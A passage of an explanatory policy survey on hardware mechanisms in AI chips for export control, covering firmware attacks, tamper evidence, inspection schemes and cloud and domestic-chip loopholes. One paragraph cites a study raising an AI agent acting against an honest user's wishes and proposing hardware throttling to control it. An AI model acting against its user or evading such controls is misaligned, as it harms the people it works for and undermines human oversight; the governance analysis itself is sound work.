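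This is a good reply for physical attacks on every chip. It is weaker if a laboratory can take apart a few chips, discover a flaw, and exploit it on all the others through software. Ansari worries more about a state that inserts a back door during design or manufacture, since this could compromise a whole production run. For Fixed Set, N may be small even if the attacker has thousands of chips, because a few compromised chips could connect many pods.

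How hard the attacks would be is also unsettled. In 2024 Petrie judged that attacks on licensing firmware would probably be difficult if the chips had a few common security features, but in 2025 warned that such firmware could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari doubts that the small licensing circuits Petrie proposed instead have enough room for proper defences.

Manufacturers can at least patch a firmware flaw after someone discovers it. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from running without up-to-date firmware, so the chip's owner could not refuse the patch. This would limit how long attackers could exploit a shared flaw, unless the flaw also let them disable the module.

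### Evidence of tampering or proof against it

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice tampering.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. He expects companies and non-state groups to mostly comply if evasion costs more than compliance. For states, he thinks it is enough that an attack leaves traces others can find later. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites rather than trying to make misuse physically impossible.

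Tamper evidence is appealing partly because tamper-proofing is so difficult. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, citing both the RAND and CNAS reports. AI chips need powerful cooling and fast data connections, and both have to pass through any protective enclosure. CNAS recommends tamper evidence as the next step and tamper-proofing later, when it could make inspections less necessary.

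Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody examines the chip and the owner cares about the result. Both conditions could hold under a treaty, because its members would have agreed to inspections and could respond to a violation. Neither is likely to hold for a smuggled chip in China, where BIS can do little and the holder is already evading the rules.

The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Avellar notes that the IAEA's early focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each country. Similarly, a perfect seal on every declared chip would not help find an undeclared data centre.

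Avellar also suggests a way to examine chips without visiting the data centre. BIS would pick chips at random from a registry and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Staff there could look for signs of tampering, and a missing chip would itself be a warning. This could work well against a shell company that wants to keep buying chips, but it would do little against a government that already has all the chips it needs.

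### Threats outside the model

These analyses mostly assume that the adversary is a person or organisation that should not have the chip, or should not use it in a certain way. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) criticise this assumption because it leaves out the AI system itself. A chip could have a valid licence and be in the right country while an AI agent running on it acted against the wishes of an honest user.

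Ma and Forzani propose instead to slow the chip gradually by restricting parts of its memory system, using controls that software cannot reach. In simulations, cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Their criticism identifies a real gap, although a mechanism for catching smugglers can work without closing it. They also assume that even an attacker with physical access cannot alter the hardware on the chip, which leaves out the problem that most concerns RAND and IAPS.

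A Chinese company can avoid the mechanisms altogether by renting computing power from a foreign data centre. The chips are where their owner declared them, so they pass every location check. According to Avellar, US export rules did not directly regulate this kind of access as of July 2026. BIS can attach conditions about cloud services to a chip's export licence, and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access when national security or foreign policy is at risk.

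The other route is to use chips made in China, which the United States cannot require to contain a HEM. Ansari points out that the approach depends on a few companies outside China dominating advanced chip manufacturing. The assessments he cites differ on how long this will last. One describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas, while another finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival country's chip development.
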